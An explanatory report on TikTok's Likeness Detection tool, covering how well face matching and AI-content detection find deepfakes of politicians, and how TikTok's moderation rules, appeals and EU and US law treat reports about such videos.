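The tests so far used photographs and videos of real people, but Likeness Detection has to recognise a senator's face in a deepfake. How well this works depends on how the forger made the deepfake.

The easiest deepfake to match is a lip-sync, in which the forger takes a real video of a senator's speech and changes the mouth to fit new words. Most of the face is still the senator's, so the score should be close to that of the original recording, even though the video can be very deceptive.

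In a face swap, an actor performs the scene and software puts a senator's face over the actor's. For *DeepFakes: a New Threat to Face Recognition?* (2018), Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel made face-swapped videos using pairs of similar-looking people and ran them through two well-known face recognition systems, VGG and FaceNet. VGG accepted 85.62% of the fakes as the person whose face the researchers had added, and FaceNet accepted 95%.

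Korshunov and Marcel regarded those results as a security failure, since a system that controls access should reject a fake face. The same results are good news for TikTok, because a system that matches a deepfake to the real person can be used to find deepfakes of that person.

The quality of the swap makes a big difference to matching. Lingzhi Li and colleagues compared several face-swapping methods in their 2019 paper on FaceShifter, a system they had developed. They took 10 frames from each of 1,000 swapped videos and used a recognition model to find the closest face among the source videos by cosine similarity. The closest face was the right one 97% of the time with FaceShifter, 82% with an earlier method called DeepFakes, and 54% with FaceSwap, which relies on older computer graphics techniques.

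That test is easier than TikTok's task in one way, because the software only had to choose the nearest of about 1,000 sources. It could succeed with a low score as long as the other sources scored lower. TikTok must also reject millions of strangers, so a swap whose source ranked first in the test might still score below TikTok's threshold.

Many modern face-swapping programs also use face embeddings. Their developers train them to produce a face whose embedding is close to the target's, so the fakes tend to match the target closely in any system that compares embeddings. As forgers move to better programs, their fakes should therefore become easier to match, even if they are harder for people to spot.

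Face swaps don't fully match the senator, partly because many replace only the middle of the face and leave the actor's forehead, jaw and ears. *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer* (Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that uses this by checking whether the inner and outer parts of a face belong to the same person. In an ordinary face matcher, the mixture can make the embedding less like the senator's and more like the actor's. If the actor had also enrolled, the video might even appear in his dashboard.

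Commercial services have shown the same pattern of partial success. Shahroz Tariq and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested several companies' face recognition services on deepfakes of celebrities. The highest rate at which a service named the intended celebrity was 78%. Services named some celebrity, not necessarily the intended one, much more often, at rates of up to 99.9%. In TikTok's tool, a wrong match would send a notice to the wrong public figure, and the real victim would not be notified.

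Cartoons, puppets and heavily stylised videos are likely to score lower still, because recognition models learn mainly from photographs. For WebCaricature, a 2017 test, Jing Huo and colleagues collected about 6,000 caricatures of 252 people and measured how well software could match them to photographs. Their best method ranked the right person first only about half the time, though someone familiar with the people drawn would recognise many of the caricatures. Missing a cartoon may not matter much, since few viewers would take it for real footage. The greater worry is a realistic video with a strong beauty filter, which viewers could still believe.

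Some forgers will try to avoid detection. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned glasses frames that made face recognition software fail to recognise the wearer or mistake him for somebody else. A forger has more freedom than they did because he can change any pixel in the video. But TikTok shows matches only to the enrolled person, so the forger can't directly check whether a trick has worked. He would have to test it on other software and hope that it also fooled TikTok's.

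A generated face can also resemble the senator even if nobody meant to copy her. A video generator asked for "a female politician giving a speech" might produce a woman who looks like her. The face belongs to no real person, so the score can't be used to tell whether the resemblance is accidental. If the caption names the senator, viewers may think the woman is her, whatever the score.

Even a very high score doesn't show that a video is fake. A genuine interview with the senator should score at least as well as the best deepfake of her, because it shows her actual face. YouTube warns creators that its tool may return real footage of them, including clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded. To leave out real footage, TikTok needs a separate way to tell whether somebody used AI to make or alter the video.

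## How does TikTok tell a deepfake from real footage?

Most TikTok videos of a leading politician are genuine speeches, interviews and news clips, so a face match is of little use without evidence that somebody used AI.

TikTok says it identifies AI use in videos through labels that creators add, Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and its own detection models. It has not disclosed which of these Likeness Detection uses. All four can show only that AI was used, not that the video is deceptive or that the person shown objects to it.

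### Search labelled videos or check every match?

TikTok describes the tool as a search of AI-generated content, but it has not explained how it separates that content from everything else.

The simplest design would search only videos that already have an AI label. This would take little computing power and return little genuine footage, but it would miss every deepfake that TikTok had failed to label. The deepfakes it did find would also matter least, because the label already tells viewers that the video involves AI.

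Alternatively, TikTok could look for an enrolled senator's face in every upload and run a deepfake detector on each match. This could find unlabelled fakes. However, the software would have to analyse the faces in everybody's real videos, and any real speech that the detector mistook for a fake would end up in the senator's dashboard.

A mixture of the two seems more likely. TikTok already uses detection models for labelling, and it could also keep a record of videos that look suspicious but don't warrant a public label. If TikTok wrongly labelled a real speech, it would suggest to every viewer that the senator never gave it, whereas a wrong alert would take up a few seconds of her office's time. TikTok could therefore label a video only when a model's score is above, say, 0.95, but search it for enrolled faces when the score is above 0.5.

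Enrolled people may be able to tell that TikTok searches more than AI-labelled videos if their dashboard lists any without that label in the app.

### Creators' own labels

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and gives them a switch for doing so. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, explains that viewers then see the words "Creator labeled as AI-generated". When TikTok itself identifies AI-generated content, it uses the label "AI-generated".

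Creators may instead disclose AI use in a hashtag, a sticker or the description. Stanusch and colleagues point out that viewers can easily miss these disclosures, since a hashtag at the end of a long description stays hidden until viewers expand it. Likeness Detection could miss them too if it checks only for the official label.

Creators' AI labels are reliable only if the creators are honest. Someone who fakes a video of a bribe to fool voters has no reason to label it, even if the law requires it. People can also label real footage as AI. If a hidden camera filmed a minister taking a bribe, her supporters could repost the recording with an AI label to make it look fake.

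### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are a record stored with a file. When a program that supports them makes or edits a video, it records what it did, for example that a generative model produced the whole clip. It also adds a hash, a short code computed from the video's data, and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can then recompute the hash and check the signature. If somebody has changed the video or the record, the check fails.

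The signature makes Content Credentials hard to forge, but they are easy to remove. Filming the screen or screen-recording the video creates a new file without them. In *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, a July 2026 talk about TikTok's system, Wu calls such metadata "trivially removable".

TikTok began reading Content Credentials in 2024. At the time, TikTok and the software company Adobe stressed that the credentials would not identify all the AI content on the platform (Fortune, 2024).

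Some AI tools also mark their output as AI-made in a way that other companies' systems don't detect. IPTC, a news industry standards body, describes images from Meta's AI that Instagram recognised as AI-made but TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them using a different metadata field.

Even when the credentials are intact, a platform may not act on them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on TikTok and seven other platforms. TikTok added no warning, although it had promised the year before to label such videos. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open, and all eight platforms removed the credentials. The test used only one video, so it can't show how often this happened.

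### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Software typically changes many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The pattern extends across the frame, so the detector may still find it after someone crops or compresses the video.

TikTok said in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that it would watermark both content made with its own AI tools and uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. A video from another company's generator can then keep the watermark even if someone later removes its credentials.

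TikTok calls its watermark VeraDura, Sina reports. According to Wu, TikTok was watermarking millions of items a day by July 2026 and could recognise them when users uploaded them again. The watermark also serves as a backup if an item loses its Content Credentials, presumably because TikTok can read an identifier from it and look up the original record.

VeraDura can't identify a fake that was never marked with it. A forger can run a free video model on his own computer and produce a file with neither credentials nor a watermark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google and OpenAI use a different watermark, SynthID, and that Meta uses one called Content Seal. The reports on TikTok's system do not mention either of these.

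Editing can also damage a watermark. EBU Spotlight cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis that found Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. It also reports that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image when someone photographed it on a screen. VeraDura may be sturdier, but TikTok has published no figures on how often it survives such changes.

Even a correctly read watermark can mislead. For example, if a student uses one of TikTok's AI effects to change the background of a senator's genuine speech, the watermark correctly shows that AI was used, although the senator said every word.

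### The public file checker

The file checker that TikTok launched alongside Likeness Detection looks for two kinds of mark, Content Credentials and VeraDura. *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Users download the file they are unsure about, upload it through a web browser and get an answer within seconds. Accepted formats include JPG, PNG and WebP for images up to 20 MB, and MP4, MOV and MP3 for video and audio up to 100 MB.

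The checker covers material made with TikTok's AI features and with CapCut, Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic, all owned by ByteDance. Kitson reports that TikTok promises to delete each file immediately after the check and not to train AI on it.

A mark found by the checker is strong evidence of AI use, because ordinary camera footage is very unlikely to contain one by accident. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence that footage is real, because the file may come from another company's generator, and the checker can miss even ByteDance's own files. According to EBU Spotlight, TikTok says this can happen when somebody has stripped out the metadata, the watermark has degraded, or the file is older than the marking system.

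Detection tools of this kind often miss content made by their own company's AI. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran 243 tests on detection tools from AI companies, including TikTok. Only one company's tool recognised every image made by that company's own AI.

Making the checker public may also help forgers. In November 2025, TikTok said only it could read the watermark, which made the mark harder for others to remove. Now a forger can edit a fake made with CapCut, upload it to the checker and keep editing until the checker finds nothing. TikTok could limit checks per person, but a limit is harder to enforce when people don't need an account.

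### Detection models

If a forger uses a generator that leaves no marks and doesn't label the result, TikTok has to rely on its detection models. Developers train these models on large collections of real and AI-made videos until they can score how likely a new video is to be AI-made. The models may detect lip movements that don't match the sound, skin that flickers between frames, or statistical patterns that cameras don't produce.

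TikTok has not published how its models work. Nvidia has described a similar product in more detail, according to EBU Spotlight. That product looks for statistical traces that are common in AI-generated video, scores each frame and calculates an overall probability that the video is synthetic.

Detection models may produce only a small share of TikTok's labels. In November 2025, the company listed them among its labelling methods. But in its July 2026 announcement, as reproduced in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*, TikTok credits the labels to Content Credentials, creators and watermarks, and doesn't mention detection models. The omission may just be loose wording, but TikTok would also have reason to be cautious about relying on these models, because they can mistake a genuine video for a fake, whereas a valid signed record rarely misstates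 how a program made a file.

### What share of AI videos gets a label?

By its latest count, TikTok has labelled more than 5 billion videos as AI-generated since 2023, Phelippeaux reports. We can't tell what share TikTok catches, because nobody knows how many AI-generated videos are on the platform, including the unlabelled ones. TikTok would have labelled about 83% of them if there were 6 billion, but only 25% if there were 20 billion.

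The totals also depend on what TikTok counts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* cites a figure of over 4 million labelled videos within a year, from a TikTok risk assessment under EU law. The total TikTok announced in November 2025 was 1.3 billion, hundreds of times higher. The assessment may have covered fewer countries or only some kinds of label.

Independent audits give a better idea of the share of AI videos that platforms label. In October 2025, Indicator posted AI videos on five platforms to see which ones would be labelled. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of the 516 posts. TikTok labelled the videos made with its own in-app tool and none of the others.

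By March 2026, TikTok had improved. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and TikTok labelled about a third of those posted there. YouTube labelled roughly half, and LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

Researchers can also collect videos already on the platform and judge for themselves which are AI-generated. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged each video without seeing its labels or hashtags. They found 183 AI-generated results in the first round and 161 in a second round ten days later.

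*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no visible label on 58% of the AI content in its first round of TikTok searches and 41% in its second. Creators had added all but one of the labels on the rest, so at that time TikTok's automatic methods added almost no labels beyond the creators' own, at least in these searches.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites a 2025 study by Kuipers in which only 38% of TikTok videos and 52% of YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags had a platform label. Both figures are surprisingly low, because many of the creators had presumably used the hashtags to disclose their use of AI, and software can easily read a hashtag.

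These audits measured public labels, so they don't directly show what Likeness Detection can find. But if Likeness Detection searches only labelled videos, the gaps in labelling would severely limit it. Hostile deepfakes probably get labels even less often than Indicator's test posts, since Indicator used well-known companies' tools and a forger can choose a tool that leaves no marks.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

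Detection models usually do worse on new material than on the kind their developers trained them on. In Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, the best accuracy was about 83% on a public set of test videos but only about 65% on 10,000 videos the contestants had never seen.

Deepfakes that have circulated online are even harder to detect. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple manipulations could fool them, especially with video. Another benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, includes 45 hours of video collected from social media and from users of a detection service. By a standard measure, open-source video detectors performed 50% worse on this benchmark than on older ones.

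TikTok may have better models than these, trained on its own uploads. Unlike outside testers, it can also see who posted a video and what else the account has posted. In July 2026, it said it would test better ways of detecting accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine.

In tests for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), detectors recognised real images more reliably than fakes, and did well with iPhone recordings and news clips downloaded from the internet. This is encouraging for TikTok, because many real videos of politicians are of this kind.

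But most of the detectors missed AI edits to real pictures. The White House, for example, had posted an altered photograph of an arrested woman, and they classified it as real. A lip-synced speech may cause the same problem, since nearly everything in the frame except the mouth is real.

Some detectors also flag real images as AI-generated. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war. ScamAI flagged six, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The sample is small, but the results vary so much that knowing TikTok uses a detection model tells us little about how often that model is wrong.

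### Eight deepfakes in 58 alerts

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly wrong alerts when deepfakes are rare. Suppose people post 1,000 genuine videos and 10 deepfakes of a candidate every day, and TikTok runs a detector on all of them. The detector catches 80% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones:

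- Deepfakes flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- Genuine videos flagged: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Share of alerts that are deepfakes: 8 / (8 + 50) = 8/58, or about 14%

The detector classifies nearly 95% of the videos correctly, but about six out of seven of its alerts are wrong, and it misses two deepfakes. Most alerts are wrong because genuine videos outnumber deepfakes 100 to 1, so a small error rate on the genuine videos produces more alerts than all the deepfakes do.

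TikTok could require a higher score before it sends an alert. The bottom two rows of this table show what might happen then, again with invented numbers.

| Setting | Deepfakes flagged (of 10) | Genuine videos flagged (of 1,000) | Total alerts | Share that are deepfakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 8 | 50 | 58 | 14% |
| Stricter | 6 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Very strict | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75% |

Searching only labelled videos would produce something like the bottom row. If TikTok labelled a third of the deepfakes, as it did with Indicator's posts in March, the candidate would see about three of the ten and very little genuine footage. Her dashboard would look very accurate, but she would have no way of knowing that the search had missed the other seven.

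The share of correct alerts would also change from day to day. If a fake went viral and people posted 100 deepfakes in a day instead of 10, the loose setting would flag 80 of them along with the same 50 genuine videos, so about 62% of the alerts would be correct. The tool would be less precise on quiet days, when staff are deciding whether the dashboard is worth checking. All these figures assume perfect face matching, and false matches would add more wrong alerts.

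In practice, many of the 1,000 genuine videos would be copies of the same few clips. If the detector wrongly flagged a badly lit interview, it would probably flag most of the copies too. The company could group the copies so the candidate's staff would only have to review the interview once. TikTok probably has the technology to do this, since it already tries to catch similar versions of misleading videos it has identified.

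Without grouping, reviewing 58 alerts at 30 seconds each would take 29 minutes a day. A national campaign could probably spare that time to catch the two deepfakes that the stricter setting would miss.

The person in a video, or their staff, may also know things that outside reviewers don't. Stanusch and colleagues' annotators could not decide whether six videos found under #zelensky were AI-generated, and they stayed cautious when no official source could confirm that a video was authentic. The Ukrainian president's press office could probably have settled most of those cases in minutes.

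## What can an enrolled person do with a match, and how does TikTok review the report?

An enrolled person can report a match, but only TikTok can remove the video. TikTok may leave up a video that a public figure never agreed to, because it allows some AI videos of politicians and celebrities, such as jokes. It bans others, such as false endorsements. TikTok has not published a deadline for deciding on a report.

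### What the dashboard lets people do

Reporting a video or an account is the only action that Phelippeaux and Kitson mention.

The launch coverage doesn't mention an option to approve videos, though TikTok may have built something like it. This would be useful to campaigns that make AI clips of their own candidates. If a party posts an AI video of its leader and 300 supporters repost it, her dashboard could fill with copies she is happy with. She could hide them all with one approval if TikTok can recognise the copies.

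The coverage doesn't mention a way to ask for a label either. A mayor might not mind a realistic AI video of herself breakdancing if it were labeled as AI. TikTok requires a label on realistic AI content, so it might respond to her report by adding one. But she apparently can't request that outcome, so reporting the video risks getting a harmless joke removed.

She can also do what any other user can, such as post a denial. If a forger has changed the mouth movements in a video her campaign filmed, the campaign can file a copyright report, a separate process that TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) mentions. This wouldn't work for a fake made from a television interview, because the broadcaster normally owns that footage.

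Reporting an account can achieve more than reporting a video, because TikTok can take down everything on the account with one decision. Under the 2023 rules, TikTok banned accounts that posed as a real person by using the person's name, image or biographical details without disclosing it. Parody and fan accounts were allowed if they identified themselves as such in the account name, not only in the @username. An account called "Minister Rossi" would therefore have broken the rule even if its username was @rossi_parody.

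TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026). Most were presumably spam accounts that didn't imitate anyone in particular, so the figure is weak evidence of how TikTok would handle a convincing impersonation of a minister.

### The rules on AI videos of public figures

The current version of TikTok's Community Guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, two months before the global launch. It replaced a version from September 2025, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. 黃 describes the new version as clearer in language and structure, and doesn't mention any change to the rules on likenesses. Those rules are therefore probably still in place, although TikTok may have reworded them, as it had already done twice since 2023.

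In 2023, TikTok banned AI media that used public figures for political or commercial endorsements. It also banned AI media of public figures that broke its other rules, such as those against hate speech, sexual exploitation and serious harassment. It allowed public figures to appear in artistic and educational AI media, and gave the examples of a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance and a historical figure in a history lesson.

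TikTok (2024) added that AI content may be harmful "even when appropriately labeled", and banned content that "falsely shows public figures in certain contexts". BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, lists being bullied, making an endorsement and being endorsed among these contexts. The 2024 guidelines have a more detailed list, which also includes false scenes of a public figure committing a crime or taking a position on a political issue.

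In 2025, TikTok replaced the short version of this rule with a ban on content "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals". MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* describes the change as an expansion of the rule, but BusinessGhana notes that the new version no longer mentions endorsements and asks whether TikTok meant to allow AI endorsements that celebrities had approved.

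The change makes little difference to a fake political endorsement, since an election is clearly a matter of public importance. A fake in which a finance minister recommends a shampoo is harder to judge. Shampoo isn't a matter of public importance, so the rule would apply only if TikTok decided that the video harmed the minister. The broader wording lets TikTok deal with kinds of fake it didn't foresee, but makes its decisions harder to predict for the people shown and for satirists.

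An otherwise acceptable video can break the rules just because it lacks a label. In 2023, TikTok banned realistic AI scenes that the creator had not clearly disclosed. It also banned editing or splicing footage, with or without AI, in a way that might mislead people about real events. If opponents cut the word "not" out of a politician's speech, she could report the video under this rule, but Likeness Detection might never find it because the footage is real.

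### Why lack of consent may not be enough

TikTok's guidelines don't promise to remove every AI video of a person that she hasn't approved, though a politician could reasonably expect that after reading some accounts of the tool. AFP's story on CP24 describes it as a way to find and report AI content that uses people's image without consent. During the July test, Priyadarshini (2026) wrote of "unauthorized AI likenesses" in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. Kitson calls the videos that people report "violations".

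How much consent matters depends on who is in the video. In 2023, TikTok defined public figures as people aged 18 or over with a significant public role, such as government officials, politicians, business leaders and celebrities. Its rule for advertisements is stricter. *Misleading and false content*, part of TikTok's advertising policy, bans misuse of a public figure's likeness "without their permission, particularly in misleading contexts".

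This table combines the advertising policy with the versions of the Community Guidelines from 2023 to 2025.

| Who the AI video shows | When TikTok bans it | Does permission matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone under 18 | Whenever it shows their likeness | No |
| A private adult | When TikTok learns that they didn't agree to it | Yes |
| A public figure, in an ordinary video | When it is misleading or harmful, for example a false endorsement | Not by itself |
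| A public figure, in an advertisement | When it misuses their likeness without permission | Yes |

The people who can enroll are therefore mostly those with the weakest claim to removal. A senator can have TikTok search for AI videos of her, but her lack of consent isn't enough to get them removed, as it would be for a private adult. She has to show that each video breaks some other rule.

People on the borderline between private and public figure could benefit from being treated as private. A teacher who runs for a regional parliament arguably becomes a politician when she enters the race, and may then lose the right to have a video removed simply because she didn't agree to it. A cooking creator with 80,000 followers might not count as a celebrity, but news reports describe the tool as being for public figures. TikTok has not said whether it would treat her as one when reviewing her reports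 if she enrolls.

If TikTok required politicians' consent, satirists would need permission from the people they were mocking, and few politicians would give it. That is a good reason to give politicians less control. A politician could reply that satirists managed for centuries with drawings and impressions, and that a realistic video of her saying something she never said is different. Her argument is strong against videos that could fool people, many of which TikTok already bans, but much weaker against a video that nobody would mistake for real.

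Consent can still affect the decision indirectly. The 2024 rule applied to videos that *falsely* showed a public figure making an endorsement. If a candidate supports a colleague and approves an AI video in which she says so, the endorsement isn't false, but it would be if a stranger had invented her support. A reviewer may not be able to tell the difference by watching, so a report from the candidate, whose identity TikTok has already checked, is useful evidence.

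### Who reviews a report?

Kitson writes that reports go directly to TikTok's security staff. This suggests a person reviews each one, but TikTok has not promised that. Software could sort the reports first or decide the ones that look simple.

TikTok detected and handled more than 85% of violations automatically in 2025, according to VietNamNet's *TikTok rolls out new global rules on content safety and control*. Its software is good at recognising copies of videos that TikTok has already banned, but it is probably worse at judging whether a song about a mayor is a joke, because that can depend on local events and on what viewers already know.

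Videos that reach the dashboard may be unusually hard to judge. TikTok's software has probably already removed the fakes it classified with high confidence as breaking the rules, so many of those left will be videos it classified as acceptable or couldn't classify.

The outside fact-checkers TikTok pays could find out whether a candidate withdrew from a race, for example by calling her campaign and checking its public statements. They don't remove videos, so TikTok's moderators would still have to apply the rules. Fact-checkers are also little help in judging whether viewers would take a parody seriously, since everyone may already agree that the events in it never happened.

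TikTok has a separate US operator with authority over moderation there. The operator was apparently using the existing rules when it took over, since TikTok told California that year that the Community Guidelines had not changed since its previous report. But if a French candidate reports a video uploaded in Ohio, it is unclear which company would decide, or whether one company's decision would apply on the other's service.

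### Removal, labels and appeals

TikTok can remove a video, add an AI label to it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. It can also penalise the account that posted it.

Showing a video to fewer people usually means keeping it out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos where most people watch TikTok. The video stays on the uploader's profile, and people with the link can still watch it. In 2023, TikTok temporarily kept content out of the feed while fact-checkers reviewed it. TikTok has not said whether it does the same with likeness reports. If it does, a fake would stop spreading in the feed while the victim waited for a decision. But a politician could also slow down any video in her dashboard by reporting it, and even a short delay might be enough for her in the last two days of a campaign.

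A label is a sensible response to a realistic, harmless AI video but a poor one to a false endorsement, which TikTok has treated as harmful even when labeled. Viewers can also miss a label, and it can disappear when someone downloads the video and shares it elsewhere.

TikTok's usual penalty for an account is a strike, which expires after 90 days. The company bans accounts that collect too many strikes, and can ban an account immediately for a very serious violation. The 2023 rules called for banning accounts for impersonation, and TikTok could also ban any new accounts the impostor created. These penalties may not deter a forger who uses each account only once.

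If TikTok removes or restricts a video, the uploader can appeal in the app, and TikTok restores the video if it finds on review that it made a mistake. The launch coverage doesn't mention a way for the enrolled person to appeal within the tool when TikTok leaves a video up, though European law gives her a right to appeal.

TikTok makes many moderation mistakes, partly because it makes so many decisions. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 211 million videos and restored about 7.5 million, or between 3% and 4%. The true error rate could be higher, since many people never appeal. These figures cover all removals, including those for nudity and spam. Reviewers may make more mistakes with political satire, which is harder to judge than most content TikTok removes.

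### Deadlines and moderation cuts

TikTok has not published a deadline for reviewing likeness reports or announced a dedicated queue for them. Kitson's phrase "directly to TikTok's security staff" might mean that enrolled people get a faster route than ordinary users, or only that they can report from the dashboard. A candidate who reports a fake on the Friday before a Sunday vote cannot know whether TikTok will decide in time.

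TikTok's overall removal speed may be a poor guide to how quickly it reviews reports. About 94% of the videos it removed in the first quarter of 2025 came down within 24 hours of being posted, but software removed most of those, many before anyone had watched them. The figure also excludes the time TikTok takes to reject a report, and videos that need a careful decision could be among the 6% that took longer.

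TikTok has also been cutting its moderation staff. In 2025, the company said that better technology would let it reduce moderation jobs and locations worldwide, AFP reported on CP24. The cuts put hundreds of jobs at risk in the UK, along with those of about 150 moderators in Berlin. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places to make it faster and more effective, with help from new technology.

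VietNamNet reports that TikTok was improving its training for moderators and that appeal rates had stayed stable as it used more AI. Stable appeal rates are mildly reassuring, because a sudden rise in wrongful removals would probably have led to more appeals. But they don't measure how often TikTok wrongly leaves a fake up, since the uploader has no reason to appeal.

The cuts could affect likeness reports more than most other moderation. Software can remove spam in any language, but judging a joke about a Greek mayor's broken promise requires a reviewer who reads Greek and either knows about the promise or has time to look it up. If TikTok has moved that work to a distant office, reviewers may have to rely on a translation. TikTok could avoid the problem by keeping a small team of local specialists for each election, and it may already have one for the 2027 votes.

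### Three videos of one candidate

Suppose a candidate for the Italian parliament opens her dashboard two weeks before the vote and finds three videos that she didn't agree to and wants removed.

In the first, an AI version of her sits at a kitchen table and urges her supporters to vote for a rival. The uploader has labelled it as AI-generated. She should report it, and TikTok should remove it. TikTok's 2023 and 2024 rules banned false political endorsements even when they were labelled, and the 2025 wording also covers this one because it misleads voters about an election.

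The reviewer still has to check whether the endorsement is false, because candidates sometimes withdraw and support a rival. Her report makes this much easier. If she has publicly denied the endorsement, a fact-checker could confirm that in a few minutes. TikTok should then look for copies, since removing one video achieves little if 40 others stay up.

In the second video, an AI version of the candidate wears a sequined suit and sings about a hospital she promised to build and never did. The video is labeled, and the account's name includes the word "parody". TikTok should leave this one up because the song is artistic content about a public figure, viewers are unlikely to think she really performed it, and criticizing her over the hospital is ordinary political speech.

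Her best argument for removal would be that the song bullies her. TikTok has banned AI videos that falsely show public figures being bullied. But satire usually makes its target look ridiculous, so if reviewers treated ridicule as bullying, they would have to remove most satire. In 2023, TikTok said it drew the line at "serious forms of harassment" and gave public figures "more latitude" than private people. That suggests a video must do much more than ridicule a public figure to count as bullying. A sexually humiliating video would meet that standard, but a song about a hospital would not.

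Small changes could make the song unacceptable. If the singer told people to vote on Monday when the polls close on Sunday, the video could break the rule against false information about voting. Or someone might post, without the label, only the eight seconds in which the AI candidate pauses between verses and says, "I never meant to build it". That clip could fool people, and TikTok should remove it while leaving the full song up. Software that groups similar videos might treat the clip and the song the same way, so a person ought to check.

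The third video is a genuine phone recording in which the candidate tells a farmer that she doesn't care about his village. The face matcher has correctly recognised her, but the AI detector has wrongly classified the dark, shaky footage as AI-generated. The candidate remembers the conversation, so she should leave the match alone. If she reports it, TikTok should reject the report.

This is the hardest of the three cases for TikTok because the detector score and the complaint both wrongly suggest that the video was made with AI, and the complaint comes from the person best placed to know what happened. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as the original file from the phone, a second recording or an account from the farmer. A moderator with hundreds of videos to review may not look for it.

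Keeping the recording up with an AI label wouldn't help either, because voters would think the candidate had never said those words. She might prefer the label to removal, since she could cite it as proof that her opponents had faked the video. The uploader could appeal, but the election might be over by then.

### Could politicians report their critics?

A politician could misuse reports by claiming that criticism, such as the parody song, is harassment, or that real footage, such as the phone recording, is fake.

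Politicians have misused reporting systems before. In 2014, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that a Spanish company had filed copyright complaints on behalf of Ecuadorian officials. In response, YouTube and other sites removed critical videos, including material about the country's president, Rafael Correa.

Likeness reports are less powerful than copyright complaints. Under US copyright law, a platform that doesn't act quickly on a valid complaint risks being sued, so it has a strong reason to remove the video first and consider objections later. TikTok can reject a likeness report under its own rules. YouTube has also said that its tool doesn't guarantee removal and that it weighs parody and satire. This discretion protects a politician's critics, but it also means she may be unable to get an unauthorised video removed.

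Even careful reviewers would remove some legitimate videos if politicians sent enough reports. Suppose 1,000 politicians each report 100 videos during a campaign, and 80 of each 100 are jokes or real clips that should stay up. If reviewers wrongly remove 5% of those 80,000 videos, 4,000 legitimate videos come down. If a quarter of the uploaders appeal and all of them win, 3,000 still stay down. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why TikTok needs both an appeal for uploaders and some way to discourage careless reports. It could, for example, give lower priority to politicians whose reports it usually rejects.

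Calling a real video fake may help a politician less than she hopes. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in experiments published in the *American Political Science Review*. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but generally not when they had seen it on video. However, the participants didn't see a platform back up the denial. If TikTok removed the video or labelled it as AI, the politician's claim would presumably be more convincing.

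TikTok has not announced plans to publish how many reports it gets from politicians in each country and how many it rejects, which could make misuse easier to spot. It also has not announced plans to tell uploaders when a removal began with a likeness report, which could help journalists and satirists recognise a pattern.

Reviewing reports carefully can't prevent every misuse, because a politician can benefit from the dashboard without reporting anything. It gives her office a regularly updated list of people who make AI videos of her, including those only making fun of her. The videos are public, but finding them by hand would take a lot of work, and many are on small accounts that her staff would never have come across. In a country where insulting an official is a crime, the police could use the list to find satirists. TikTok could reduce the danger by hiding usernames until the enrolled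 person files a report, or by not offering the tool to officials in those countries.

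## What does the law require of TikTok when a person's likeness is faked?

In the European Union, TikTok must respond promptly when somebody notifies it of an illegal deepfake, but the law doesn't give a deadline in hours. In the United States, it has a 48-hour deadline, but only for intimate images. Whether any other fake of a politician is illegal depends mostly on national or state law.

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | How fast |
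|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 (EU) | Services that host users' content, including TikTok | A notice that specific content is illegal | "Timely", with no number of hours |
| Digital Services Act, Article 35 (EU) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A serious risk to society, for example to elections | Continuously, with a risk assessment at least once a year |
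| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Companies that provide AI tools, and people who use them professionally | Generating AI content or publishing a deepfake | Mark the file when making it; tell viewers by the time they first see it |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Platforms for users' content | A valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | People and companies that make or distribute replicas | Lack of consent; for platforms, a valid notice | Not in force |
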